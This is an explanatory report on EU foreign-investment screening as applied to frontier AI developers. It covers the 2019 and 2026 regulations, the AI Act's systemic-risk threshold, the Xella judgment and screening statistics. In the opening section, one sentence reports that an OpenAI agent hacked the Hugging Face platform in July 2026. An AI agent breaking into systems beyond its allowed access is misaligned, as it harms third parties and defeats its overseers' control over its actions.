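# EU investment screening as a lever over frontier AI developers

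## What investment screening is and who holds the power in the EU

In investment screening, a government examines a foreign investment in a domestic company and then approves it, approves it on conditions, prohibits it or orders it undone, on grounds of security or public order. In the European Union, the member states do the screening within a framework of EU law, currently Regulation (EU) 2019/452, the 2019 regulation. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), the 2026 regulation, entered into force in July 2026 and will replace it on 17 January 2028.

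Frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models among the most capable in the world, are an awkward target for investment screening. The EU may worry about who controls such a company or about what its models do. Screening applies only to share purchases and similar deals, so it is unclear how much it can do about either worry.

A foreign shareholder might use its control over an AI developer to pass trained models or customer data to its home government, threaten to cut off service during a diplomatic dispute, or move the research team abroad. This is owner risk. It depends on who holds the stake, so a different buyer might not pose it. Model risk is the danger that a model has harmful capabilities, causes an accident or is misused, whoever owns the developer. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an OpenAI agent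 hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, in July 2026. A change in OpenAI's shareholders probably would not have prevented that.

The EU's main tool against model risk is the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to evaluate the most capable models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers took effect.

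The two risks overlap. A new owner could cut a developer's safety testing, which could make its models less safe. Rules on models can also reduce the risk from foreign states. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act lists a duty to protect the most capable models and their physical infrastructure against theft, and this also guards against a foreign state that cannot buy a developer and tries to steal its models instead.

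### Which AI companies are at issue

The 2026 regulation uses the AI Act's definitions to decide which AI companies need approval for a foreign investment. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of those definitions, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other products. The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release. That exception could matter for a young laboratory that attracts foreign buyers before it has put anything on the market.

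Some of these models count as general-purpose models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission's rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose at all is 10^23 operations, a hundred times less.

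A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or will cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

The first amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), left the figure of 10^25 unchanged, but it may change soon. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described it as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would soon pass, and MLex reported that France and Germany had pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. A higher threshold would also mean that fewer European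 companies fall under the compulsory approval rule for systemic-risk models, even with no change to the screening law.

Few frontier developers are European. Shortly before the Act's rules for these models began to apply, Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as developers of models the rules would cover. The first four are American and Mistral is French. An undated note on Lexis+, a legal database, cites the research institute Epoch AI as placing Mistral's Large 2 model above the 10^25 threshold. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

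Where these companies are based limits screening more than any detail of procedure. Screening under the 2026 regulation requires a "Union target", a company established under the law of a member state. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The AI Act therefore reaches all five companies on the Reuters list, while screening investments in the parent company reaches only one. The European subsidiaries of the other four are a separate and smaller matter.

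### Direct, portfolio and greenfield investment

EU screening law covers direct investment, which creates a lasting link between investor and company and lets the investor participate effectively in the company's management or control. Buying a majority of the shares clearly does this, but less can be enough, because an investor without decisive influence may still "materially impact" the company's commercial policy, behaviour or decisions, in the words of the 2026 regulation's preamble. The preamble mentions influence through shareholdings, voting rights, significant board representation and contracts, including the leverage that comes from being a supplier. Supplier leverage is especially relevant to AI because developers depend on a small number of chip and cloud companies, some of which also invest in them.

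The regulation does not cover portfolio investments, which are purchases of securities for financial return only, with no intention to influence the company. A pension fund with a small holding and no board seat is a clear example. Harder cases are common among AI companies because they tend to raise money by selling minority stakes in round after round. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026), a legal commentary, treats the position of minority shareholders without decisive influence as still open and notes that the Commission plans guidelines.

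Greenfield investment means setting up a new company or facility instead of buying into an existing one, as when a foreign developer opens a research office in Europe. The 2026 regulation counts this as foreign investment but lets each member state decide whether to screen it.

### From filing to decision

Suppose a foreign technology group agrees to buy 30% of a European AI developer in a country that requires prior authorisation, meaning that the parties may not complete the deal until the screening authority approves it. They sign a contract that makes completion depend on approval, and the buyer files the deal with the authority. The authority then carries out an initial review, which may last at most 45 calendar days under the 2026 regulation. At the end, it either clears the deal or opens an in-depth investigation.

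EU law sets no deadline for that second phase, which Wolters Kluwer calls a notable gap. The lack of a deadline probably helps the authorities, because a developer that needs money for its next training run may prefer accepting conditions now to winning an argument in six months.

If the authority finds that the investment is likely to harm security or public order, it can approve the deal subject to mitigating measures, such as limits on the buyer's voting rights or access to technology. It may prohibit the deal only if no milder measure would address the risk. The parties have a right to be heard before the authority imposes mitigating measures or a prohibition, and to challenge the decision in court.

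The 2026 regulation's preamble justifies prior authorisation on the ground that a completed deal can give "irreversible access" to sensitive information and critical technologies. An AI developer faces this risk with its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Once a buyer's engineers have copied them, ordering the buyer to hand back its shares does not undo the copying. Authorities will also have a call-in power to examine certain deals that did not need approval, even after completion, but this works much better against a buyer's future influence than against a copy already made.

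Until January 2028, national law decides these stages, and they differ widely between countries. Spain, for example, runs a single-phase procedure, and some countries let investors complete a deal before clearance.

### Who decides

The member state where the target company is established, called the host member state, makes the screening decision because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) separately protects each state's essential security interests. The 2026 regulation does not change either provision.

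The EU can harmonise how member states use their screening power. The 2026 regulation rests on two legal bases in the TFEU. Article 207 gives the EU its common commercial policy, which includes foreign direct investment. Article 114 lets it align national laws to support the internal market, the EU's area of free trade and movement. Article 114 explains why the regulation has rules on deals that are formally European, such as a purchase by the Irish subsidiary of an American group. It also addresses the problem that a foreign investor who expected a refusal in one country could enter the internal market through another that did no screening. When negotiations on the new law opened in June 2025, Croatia and Cyprus still had no screening mechanism.

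The European Parliament wanted the Commission to decide cases that affect more than one member state, but the Council, which represents the national governments, successfully opposed this. Under the cooperation mechanism, other member states may comment on a case and the Commission may issue an opinion. The host state must give these "due consideration" and explain any disagreement within seven days of its decision taking effect, but it does not have to follow them.

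Under this arrangement, the French government alone decides who may buy a French AI company, even though a model the company trains can be in use in all 27 member states and its failure or capture by a hostile owner would matter in each of them. Germany could object in writing but could not block the sale. The argument for leaving the decision with national governments is that they answer to their own voters for national security and hold the intelligence needed to judge the risks. But the host government also stands to gain jobs and investment from a sale whose risks fall partly on its neighbours. According to Wolters Kluwer, a deeper difficulty is that the EU has no agreed definition of a common security interest, so nobody can say at what point a national risk becomes a European one.

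### The limit in the EU treaties

EU law limits a host state's power to block foreign investment. Article 63 TFEU prohibits restrictions on the movement of capital. The European Commission's *Legal basis for the free movement of capital* (2020) emphasises that this covers movements to and from countries outside the EU as well as between member states. Article 49 protects freedom of establishment, the right of EU citizens and companies to set up and run businesses in other member states. Kontak, in *The application of public policy and public security reasons*, classes screening mechanisms as restrictions on capital, alongside authorisation schemes and golden shares, which are special shares that give a government rights over a company.

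States can justify such restrictions on grounds of public policy or public security. Article 65, in the Treaty's *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions*, prohibits measures that are arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on capital. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the exception narrowly and requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

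The leading case on screening arose when Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian maker of building materials, wanted to buy a Hungarian quarry company. Xella was owned through German and Luxembourg companies by a Bermudan parent, which ultimately belonged to an Irish national. The Hungarian government prohibited the purchase, arguing that Bermudan ownership would endanger the regional supply of gravel, sand and clay to builders. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the 2019 regulation did not apply, because the buyer was an EU company, and that the prohibition breached freedom of establishment. Regional gravel supply, unlike security of supply in petroleum, telecommunications or energy, cannot be a fundamental interest of society.

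The 2026 regulation has since extended EU screening rules to buyers like Xella, EU companies under foreign control, but keeps the Treaty test. White & Case's *European Court of Justice rules foreign investment screening cannot be used* treats the Xella case as a warning against protectionism disguised as screening. Ianc, Kemp and colleagues, writing for the law firm Linklaters, more broadly doubt whether the long lists of sensitive sectors in EU and national screening laws meet such a strict standard.

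A government would have a much stronger case for restricting investment in a frontier AI developer than in a quarry. The 2026 regulation's preamble lists risks to military interests, essential public services and foreign relations among the valid reasons for restrictions, and a government could plausibly cite any of these if its armed forces or ministries use the company's models. Wanting to keep a national champion domestically owned would not be enough.

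In Xella, the Court asked whether the acquisition itself could create a serious threat. A government that wanted to stop the sale of an AI developer would therefore need to show how the buyer would add to the danger (owner risk). If the company's models are already dangerous under their present owners (model risk), that is a reason to use the AI Act instead. The 2026 regulation similarly requires the host state, before it prohibits a deal, to consider whether other EU or national laws could address the risk.

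## The 2019 regulation: AI as one factor among many

The 2019 regulation, the EU's first common law on investment screening, grew out of worry about Chinese takeovers of European technology companies. In 2016 Midea, a Chinese household appliance maker, bought the German robot maker Kuka. In February 2017, France, Germany and Italy asked the Commission for stronger powers over such deals. The law that the Parliament and the Council adopted in March 2019 was more modest. It listed factors that national authorities could consider when screening a deal and required them to share information, but it gave no EU body a veto.

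Article 4 lists factors that national authorities and the Commission may consider when judging whether an investment is likely to affect security or public order. One is the effect on critical technologies. The article's examples are AI, robotics, semiconductors, cybersecurity, aerospace, defence, energy storage, quantum and nuclear technologies, nanotechnologies and biotechnologies. The others are the effects on critical infrastructure, the supply of critical inputs such as energy and raw materials, access to sensitive information, and the freedom and pluralism of the media. Buying an AI developer could affect more than one of these, for example if the company also stores medical records for its customers. Authorities may also consider the investor, including whether a foreign government controls it through ownership or significant funding.

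Article 4 of the 2019 regulation allows authorities to consider AI but does not require them to. A member state can leave AI out of its screening law or have no screening law at all. The regulation does not define AI, so it does not distinguish a laboratory that trains frontier models from a firm that sells invoice-sorting software. States that do screen must set time limits, treat investors from different non-EU countries alike, protect confidential information and let investors challenge decisions.

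Most states adopted screening laws anyway. The law firm Covington counted 14 with active screening in 2019 and 24 in October 2025. Croatia, Cyprus and Greece adopted the last three laws during 2025, according to the law firm Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, began screening only on 6 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025).

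### How governments share cases

The cooperation mechanism started in October 2020. When a national authority formally screens an investment from outside the EU, it must notify the Commission and the other member states and give details such as the investor's ownership, the value of the deal and the source of the money. They have 15 calendar days to signal that they want to comment or to ask for more information. If they ask for more information, they have 20 days to comment after receiving it.

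After an initial review (Phase 1), the Commission moves a case to a more detailed assessment (Phase 2) if the deal could affect security or public order in more than one member state or put an EU project or programme at risk. In Phase 2, it often asks about the company's customers in sensitive sectors and the investor's plans for the company. The Commission may then issue a confidential, non-binding opinion that warns of a risk, recommends measures or passes on information that the host member state lacks.

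The Commission has somewhat more influence when a deal affects an EU programme. The host state must then take "utmost account" of the Commission's opinion and explain any decision not to follow it. The original list of programmes included Horizon 2020, the EU's research fund at the time, and mentioned AI among the technologies it supported. The Commission could therefore have more influence over a deal involving an AI laboratory with a large EU research grant than over one involving a laboratory funded by venture capital.

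The mechanism also lets other member states and the Commission ask about and comment on a deal that nobody is screening, for up to 15 months after its completion. The Commission made only limited use of this power in 2024. A host state without a screening law would have had little means of acting on a comment.

### AI rises in rank in 2023

Article 4 gave AI no priority over the other technologies it listed. That began to change in June 2023, when the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the European Economic Security Strategy. The strategy identified four kinds of economic risk, including the leakage of sensitive technology to rival states, and promised a list of the technologies that mattered most.

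The Commission published that list as a recommendation on 3 October 2023. It covers ten areas:

- advanced semiconductors
- artificial intelligence
- quantum technologies
- biotechnologies
- advanced connectivity, navigation and digital technologies
- advanced sensing
- space and propulsion
- energy technologies
- robotics and autonomous systems
- advanced materials, manufacturing and recycling

The Commission judged the first four highly likely to present the most sensitive and immediate risks, and asked member states to join it in assessing them by the end of the year. It used three criteria: how far a technology could transform other fields, whether armed forces could use civilian advances in it, and whether governments could use it to violate human rights. Its examples of AI technologies included high-performance computing and cloud computing as well as language processing and computer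 vision, so an AI developer's suppliers could fall under the heading as easily as the developer itself.

None of this changed the screening law, because the recommendation was not binding and called only for a study of risks. Authorities could still ignore AI, but those that already wanted to examine an AI deal could now cite an EU document that ranked AI among the most sensitive technologies. The ranking carried over into the Commission's January 2025 recommendation on European investments abroad, which covers AI, semiconductors and quantum technologies.

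### The screening record

The Commission reports each year on what national authorities did and how the cooperation mechanism worked. Its sixth annual report covers 2025, and InfoEUROPA's *Sexto informe inversiones extranjeras directas en la Unión* (2026) dates it to 14 October 2026. The national outcomes for 2025, which Gide summarises, barely differ from those for 2024 in the fifth report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
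|---|---|---|
| Cases handled by national authorities | 3,136 | 4,773 |
| Cleared without conditions | 86% | 87% |
| Cleared with conditions | 9% | 9% |
| Prohibited | about 1% | about 1% |
| Withdrawn by the parties | 4% | 3% |

The percentages apply only to cases that authorities formally screened. In 2024 that was 41% of the total, or roughly 1,300 cases, because the rest were ineligible or needed no formal screening. The share would have been 67% without Sweden, which reported an unusually large number of cases in the first full year of its law. The 1% of screened cases that ended in prohibition amounts to about a dozen in the year, across the whole EU and every sector. Authorities attached conditions about nine times as often as they prohibited deals, so the conditions are the main place to look for screening's practical effect on companies.

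Far fewer cases reach the cooperation mechanism. Member states notified 414 in 2021, the mechanism's first full year, and 477 in 2024, a rise of 15%, according to the European Commission's *Foreign direct investment screening continues to boost EU economic security* (2025). Spain, Austria, Italy and France sent 76% of the 2024 notifications. The spread is uneven partly because national laws define formal screening differently, which affects what each state must notify.

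The European Commission closed 92% of the 2024 cases in Phase 1. It took the other 8% (about 38) to Phase 2 and issued opinions in fewer than 2% of all cases (fewer than ten). Other member states asked questions in about 10% of cases and commented on about 3%, half the previous year's share. The host state's answers usually settled their concerns.

Although Chinese takeovers prompted the regulation, the investors in notified cases were mostly from allied countries. Americans accounted for 40% of these cases in 2024, up from 33% in 2023. The British followed with 11%, investors from China and Hong Kong with 9% (up from 6%), Japan with 4%, and Canada and the United Arab Emirates with 3% each. Americans made 30% of all foreign acquisitions in the EU that year, so they were overrepresented among notified cases.

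The fifth report contains very little on AI. It breaks down the Phase 2 cases that involved critical technologies: defence made up 37%, semiconductors 21%, aerospace 16%, and "other critical technologies", including AI and robotics, 26%. These percentages fit a total of 19 cases, with five in the last group, and some or all of those five may have had nothing to do with AI. The year before, everything outside defence, semiconductors and aerospace made up 35%. There is therefore no sign that AI's promotion in the 2023 policy documents led to more in-depth reviews, although with so few cases, a couple of deals could change the comparison.

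Even that figure may leave out frontier AI developers. The Commission sorts cases by the target's main activity, and it analyses the reasons for in-depth review only for manufacturing, the source of half the Phase 2 cases. A company that trains AI models would fit better under information and communication technology, which includes software publishers and data hosts. That sector accounted for 22% of all notifications and 19% of Phase 2 cases, or about seven deals, and the report does not break them down further.

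The totals therefore do not show whether a European government has ever examined a stake in a frontier AI developer under this system, let alone what it demanded. The Commission considers transparency about individual deals "neither possible nor appropriate" because of the security interests involved. A buyer may withdraw a filing because the authority signalled a refusal or because the buyer ran out of money. The totals also omit investors who expected trouble and never filed, and purchases of stakes too small to be covered by national law. The Commission takes the steady 1% prohibition rate as evidence that the EU remains open to investment. It may be right, but the rate is also consistent with screening that deters the worst buyers in advance or fails to detect them.

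### The Xella case and buyers based in the EU

Another group of deals is missing from the EU's system for a legal reason, which became clear when Xella, a Bermudan-owned building-materials maker, tried to buy the Hungarian quarry company Janes és Társa. The deal was for all of the shares (Squire Patton Boggs, 2023). Xella was already buying around 90% of the quarry company's output, according to Mondaq's *A groundbreaking ruling in the Xella Hungary case*.

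Hungary's minister for innovation and technology classed the quarry company as strategic and blocked the sale. The minister relied on the "national interest", a ground in Hungary's 2020 screening law, as CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ Gives its Judgment in the Xella Case* explains. Xella challenged the decision before a court in Budapest, which asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such a veto.

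Both companies were Hungarian, so the judges first had to decide whether EU free-movement law applied. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay* (2023), the case had a cross-border element because Xella had a German parent company whose own parent was in Luxembourg. The judges assessed the veto solely under freedom of establishment, which protects companies formed under a member state's law even when someone outside the EU controls them. They called the veto a "particularly serious restriction" of that freedom and found no justification for it.

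The threat was also implausible on the facts. Xella already bought most of the quarry's production, and gravel and sand cost so much to move relative to their price that a foreign owner had little reason to ship them abroad. That reasoning would not help the buyer of an AI developer, because moving model weights abroad costs almost nothing.

The judgment mattered beyond quarries because it interpreted the 2019 regulation, which applies only to investors from outside the EU. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) identifies one exception, for circumvention, as when a foreign buyer sets up an artificial structure in the EU to avoid screening. A foreign group with a real business in, say, the Netherlands could buy a French or German AI developer through that business, and the regulation would not require the host state to notify anyone. National law might still cover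 the purchase, but a veto would have to pass the strict test that Hungary failed. The 2026 regulation closes this gap in January 2028.

### What the auditors and the Commission found

In December 2023 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU policies and spending work, reported that the Commission had set up a working screening framework, but with significant limitations. Some member states still had no screening, which left blind spots. The states that did screen differed in the sectors they covered and the basic concepts they used, and they sent the Commission many low-risk cases. The later figures fit that last criticism, since the mechanism closes 92% of its cases within 15 days and so probably receives many harmless ones.

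The Commission reached similar conclusions in its own evaluation, published in January 2024 with its proposal for a new regulation. The proposal drew on more than 1,200 cases, the auditors' report and an OECD study. According to the Commission, the main shortcomings are that some states have no screening mechanism, national systems differ, and there is no common set of deals that every state must screen.

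For frontier AI, the lack of screening laws in some countries mattered less than the lack of a common set of deals that every country had to screen. France and Germany already had screening laws, so the gaps elsewhere did little to expose a company like Mistral. Without that common set, each country's own law determined whether anyone had to screen the purchase of a frontier developer.

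## The 2026 regulation: which AI companies and deals need approval

The 2026 regulation introduces a common list, which the 2019 regulation lacked. From 17 January 2028, every member state must require prior authorisation for a foreign investment in a company on that list, which includes some AI developers. Whether a deal needs approval depends on what kind of AI the company works on and how much influence the investor gains, and the law is open to interpretation on both points.

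### How the AI clause changed during negotiations

| Version | AI technologies listed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, January 2024 | High-performance computing; cloud and edge computing; data analytics; computer vision, language processing and object recognition | Compulsory screening |
| Parliament, May 2025 | Generative AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations; generative AI systems trained in significant part on biological data, or designed for biotechnology, space or defence | Compulsory screening |
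| Council, June 2025 | Almost the same as the Parliament's | A factor in judging risk |
| Final text, June 2026 | General-purpose models suitable for space or defence applications; systemic-risk models; AI systems based on either | Prior authorisation |

The Commission took its examples from its October 2023 list of critical technologies. The list's headings were vague, which mattered little in a non-binding recommendation. But in a law that required investors to file their deals, a heading like "data analytics" could have covered much of the software industry.

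The Parliament adopted its amendments on 8 May 2025 by 378 votes to 173, with 24 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its position on regulation on screening foreign direct investments*. It wanted a wider law than the Commission had proposed, with compulsory screening in sectors such as media and farming, but its AI list was narrower. The European Parliament's *Screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2025) replaced the Commission's examples with a definition of an AI system and the two categories in the table, where a buyer's lawyer can at least check the compute figure.

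The amendments cite war, geopolitical tension, technology leakage and economic coercion as reasons for a stronger law. They also treat prosperity and sovereignty as interests that screening should protect, a broader idea of security than most governments wanted. In the European Parliament's *New screening rules for foreign investment in the EU*, Raphaël Glucksmann, the French member who led the Parliament's work on the law, promised investors a more predictable system.

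The Council's position, agreed on 11 June 2025, described AI in nearly the same words as the Parliament's but gave them much less legal force. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have required screening only for companies that dealt in military equipment or dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. AI appeared in a separate list of technologies that authorities had to consider when judging a deal's risks. A government could therefore have left frontier AI developers out of its screening law, unless they also dealt in listed military or dual-use items.

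The Council mainly argued that screening should be consistent with export controls. Governments already restrict exports of the listed items, and a foreign buyer could get around those restrictions by acquiring a company that makes the items. The member states also wanted to avoid giving investors the impression that Europe was closing to them, according to Agence Europe's *Member States want to keep control of foreign investment screening process*.

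Negotiators settled the AI clause in December 2025. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Direct Investment Screening Regulation review* (2025), which the Council's presidency circulated three days before the final deal, contained almost exactly the wording that became law. It explained that the new definitions followed the AI Act and depended on use in space and defence. The Parliament got AI back onto the compulsory screening list in return for giving up compulsory screening for media and farmland, which became risk factors.

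The final text also drops the Parliament's reference to biological data. A company that trains a specialised model on genomes would have needed approval for a foreign investor under the Parliament's text, but probably will not under the final one, because such a model is not general-purpose. Biotechnology remains on a separate list of technologies that authorities must consider when they assess a deal.

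The two sides reached agreement on 11 December 2025. The Parliament approved the text on 19 May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament urges Commission to protect EU sensitive sectors from dangerous foreign investments* (2026). Glucksmann used the vote to accuse member states of "wilful blindness" about foreign control of sensitive sectors. The Council approved the text on 8 June, and the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 June. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026) found that the final text made only drafting refinements to the compromise published in February.

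The Parliament also obtained a promise of further legislation. In a joint statement, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission said it intended to propose conditions for foreign investments in certain strategic sectors. The Council did not sign the statement.

### Which AI companies are on the list

Article 4(15)(c) of the new law covers companies that research or develop certain AI technologies, which are defined in point 3 of Annex I. This scope is much narrower than the European Commission's summary of the law suggests, since the summary refers to "artificial intelligence technology" without qualification.

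For semiconductors and quantum technologies, the article also covers companies that produce them, and for dual-use items it covers companies that sell them. The AI clause includes neither production nor sale, so a firm that only resells access to another company's model, or hosts the model on its servers, probably falls outside it. A cloud provider could still be on the list if its government considers it critical digital infrastructure.

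A laboratory that has not released anything is probably covered, despite the AI Act's exception for research models before their release. Annex I covers "technology or know-how" used for general-purpose models as well as the models themselves, and a laboratory preparing its first release is presumably developing such know-how.

The same words may cover suppliers, such as a company that writes software for training very large models but doesn't train one itself. But the technology must be "specifically related" to an AI system. Neither the Parliament's nor the Council's 2025 draft contains the word "specifically", and the negotiators may have added it to exclude ordinary databases, networking equipment and other products that AI developers happen to use.

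### What "suitable" for defence or space means

Annex I covers general-purpose models, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application". The suitability condition must apply to the models as well as the systems. If it applied only to the systems, which the grammar allows, every general-purpose model would be covered, and the separate entry for systemic-risk models would be pointless because all of them are general-purpose models. Wolters Kluwer also reads the condition as applying to the models, and the presidency's December 2025 explanation supports this reading.

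The word "suitable" is harder to interpret. The Parliament and the Council had both written "designed to be used in" a space or defence context, which depends on the developer's intent, whereas "suitable" depends on what the model can do. A general-purpose model that writes good code can help an engineer develop software for a drone or a satellite, so on a broad reading nearly every competent model would qualify. The systemic-risk entry would then again cover almost no additional models.

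A narrower reading would require some particular fitness for the purpose, such as training on military data, a version for classified networks or customers in the armed forces. That seems more convincing, because it makes neither entry redundant. Even so, a developer with a single defence contract would struggle to argue that its model was unsuitable for defence.

National authorities will interpret the word first, perhaps differently in different countries, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle its meaning. The Commission has promised guidelines on specific strategic sectors. In the meantime, an unsure buyer has good reason to file. Filing may delay the deal by weeks, but missing a required filing can lead to penalties and an order to undo the deal.

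### Start-ups that build on another company's model

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells a legal research assistant that runs on an American company's systemic-risk model. On a literal reading, a foreign investor who wants a significant stake in the start-up needs prior authorisation. Annex I covers systemic-risk models "or AI systems based on such models", whether or not the start-up trained the model, and the condition about defence and space does not apply to this entry.

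The list therefore includes the Lisbon start-up but, oddly, may not include a European laboratory that trains its own general-purpose model for civilian use, if that model is below the systemic-risk threshold. The start-up could leave the list by switching to a smaller model from another supplier.

The regulation could be read more narrowly. Its preamble refers to "certain" AI technologies, chosen for their strategic importance and their role in security-critical applications, and a legal research assistant hardly fits that description. The start-up might also argue that it uses AI technology without developing any.

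The literal reading still looks stronger, since negotiators added the words about AI systems based on these models in the final months and must have meant them to cover something. If national authorities adopt this reading, they could receive many filings about harmless software companies. The European Court of Auditors had already criticised the 2019 system for passing on too many low-risk cases.

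### How a buyer can know a model's status

The annex refers to systemic-risk models "within the meaning of Article 51" of the AI Act. The Commission need not have designated or listed the model. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to qualify even before its developer has notified the Commission. A buyer may therefore need approval for a deal even if there has been no official decision about the model.

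Whether a deal needs approval can also change while it is under way. Suppose a buyer signs a contract in March, when the developer's largest model has used 6 × 10^24 operations in training. In May, a new training run passes 10^25, and the parties plan to complete the deal in June. The regulation requires screening before completion but does not set a date for assessing the company's activities. It is safer to assume that the deal needs approval, because the developer was probably already working on the larger model in March.

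The developer holds most of the relevant information, so a careful buyer would ask for records of training compute, plans for future training runs and any correspondence with the Commission about Article 51. The buyer could also make completion conditional on approval. Even if the Commission has accepted the developer's argument that its model is not a systemic-risk model despite the compute used, the buyer still needs to check whether the model is suitable for defence or space.

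According to the preamble, companies in transport, energy and digital infrastructure should be able to ask the screening authority whether it considers them critical. The preamble does not mention a similar enquiry for AI developers, although member states must publish guidance on the scope of their screening laws.

### Why the scope can change without an amendment

The Parliament's and the Council's 2025 drafts both included the figure 10^25. The final text refers to Article 51 of the AI Act instead, so the compulsory list changes whenever the Commission changes the threshold in that article.

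The Commission also has some control over which AI companies' deals national authorities must examine. If it designated a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, the developer would join the compulsory list. If it accepted a developer's rebuttal, that company could come off the list. The Commission would have to justify such decisions under the AI Act's own criteria, which concern a model's capabilities and impact, not the nationality of its developer's shareholders.

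The Commission cannot amend the compulsory list in Annex I, so adding specialised biological models to it would require new legislation by the Parliament and the Council. Article 27 of the regulation does let the Commission update the list of EU programmes in Annex II and the technologies in Annex III, which authorities consider when they assess risks. It also lets the Commission delete the list of medicines in Annex IV once another EU list replaces it. The Commission must evaluate the regulation by 17 January 2031 and consider then whether the compulsory list needs to change.

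### How large a stake needs approval

The regulation sets no minimum percentage stake. The test is whether the investor has "effective participation" in the company's management or control. An investor certainly has this if it holds decisive influence, meaning it can determine the company's commercial policy alone or jointly with others. Decisive influence can exist in practice as well as through legal rights. For example, a 35% shareholder might have decisive influence if the remaining shares are so widely spread that nobody can outvote it.

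Investors with less power may also qualify, so two investors with 8% each can be treated differently. One might have only its shares, while the other might also have a board seat, a veto over the annual budget and a contract to supply most of the company's computing power. The supply contract counts towards the second investor's influence. An investor that calls itself passive but negotiates the right to appoint a director would struggle to rely on the exception for portfolio investments.

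Member states may set their own voting-rights thresholds for screening. Baker McKenzie (2026) understands the regulation to require screening of the listed sectors only "if national thresholds are met". On that view, a 12% stake could need approval in a country with a 10% threshold but not in one with a 25% threshold. But a high threshold might exempt investors that clearly have effective participation, and Article 3 prohibits national rules that undermine the regulation's objective. The text does not specify how high a threshold can be before it breaches Article 3.

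This uncertainty matters for AI developers because they raise money in rounds, and a foreign group could build up influence through several small purchases, none of which would have mattered alone. In December 2025, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief announced that they would work on investments below the control threshold and on the risks of cumulative investment.

### Foreign buyers with EU subsidiaries

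The regulation covers investments made through any EU company that a foreign investor directly or indirectly controls, which closes the gap that the Xella judgment exposed. Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that several national screening laws were already commonly understood to cover such purchases, but the judgment had made the position of those laws uncertain.

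The regulation covers a purchase by an EU company only if a foreign investor controls that company. If an American company owns 20% of a Dutch group but does not control it, the Dutch group can buy a Spanish AI developer without falling under the regulation. The reason given in the preamble is that the risks come from the power of a controlling foreign owner. This rule is simple to apply, but it could miss a foreign shareholder that has real influence over the buyer without controlling it.

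Whether an investor is foreign depends on where a company is established or, for an individual, on citizenship. A British or American company is a foreign investor. So is a Bermudan holding company, even if its ultimate owner is an Irish citizen, as in the Xella case.

The regulation generally exempts reorganisations within a corporate group if the ultimate owner stays the same. The exemption does not apply if the group adds a company to the ownership chain from a country not previously represented in it. According to the preamble, that country might force the company to share information with intelligence services.

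### Examining deals after completion

If an investor does not file in time for a deal that needs prior authorisation, the authority will have at least 24 months after completion to examine it. Member states may allow longer, and EU law sets no upper limit.

An authority can call in an investment that did not need prior authorisation for review if it has grounds to believe that the investment may affect security or public order. National law determines how long this power lasts, from a minimum of 15 months to a maximum of five years after completion.

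A screening authority can call in an investment only if it falls within the scope of the country's own screening law. If that law covers only the companies on the EU's compulsory list, the authority may have few AI deals left to call in, because investments in those companies already need prior authorisation. A government that wants to examine investments in smaller AI developers must write its law more broadly.

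The length of the period could also determine whether an authority can review an AI investment. Suppose a foreign investor buys a third of a small developer in 2028, and the developer trains its first systemic-risk model in 2030. In a country with a five-year period, the authority could still examine the original purchase. In a country with the minimum period of 15 months, it would have to wait for the investor to make another investment.

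Wolters Kluwer lists France and the Netherlands among the countries whose current sectoral screening systems lack explicit call-in provisions, while Germany and Denmark already have broad powers to review completed deals. Baker McKenzie expects the new powers to lead more investors to file as a precaution.

### Deals completed before January 2028

The 2026 regulation does not apply to investments that were completed by 17 January 2028 or were under screening on that date. A deal is complete when the parties have met the last condition for it to go ahead. If they sign a contract in December 2027 but complete the deal in February 2028, the new rules apply unless an authority was already screening it on 17 January.

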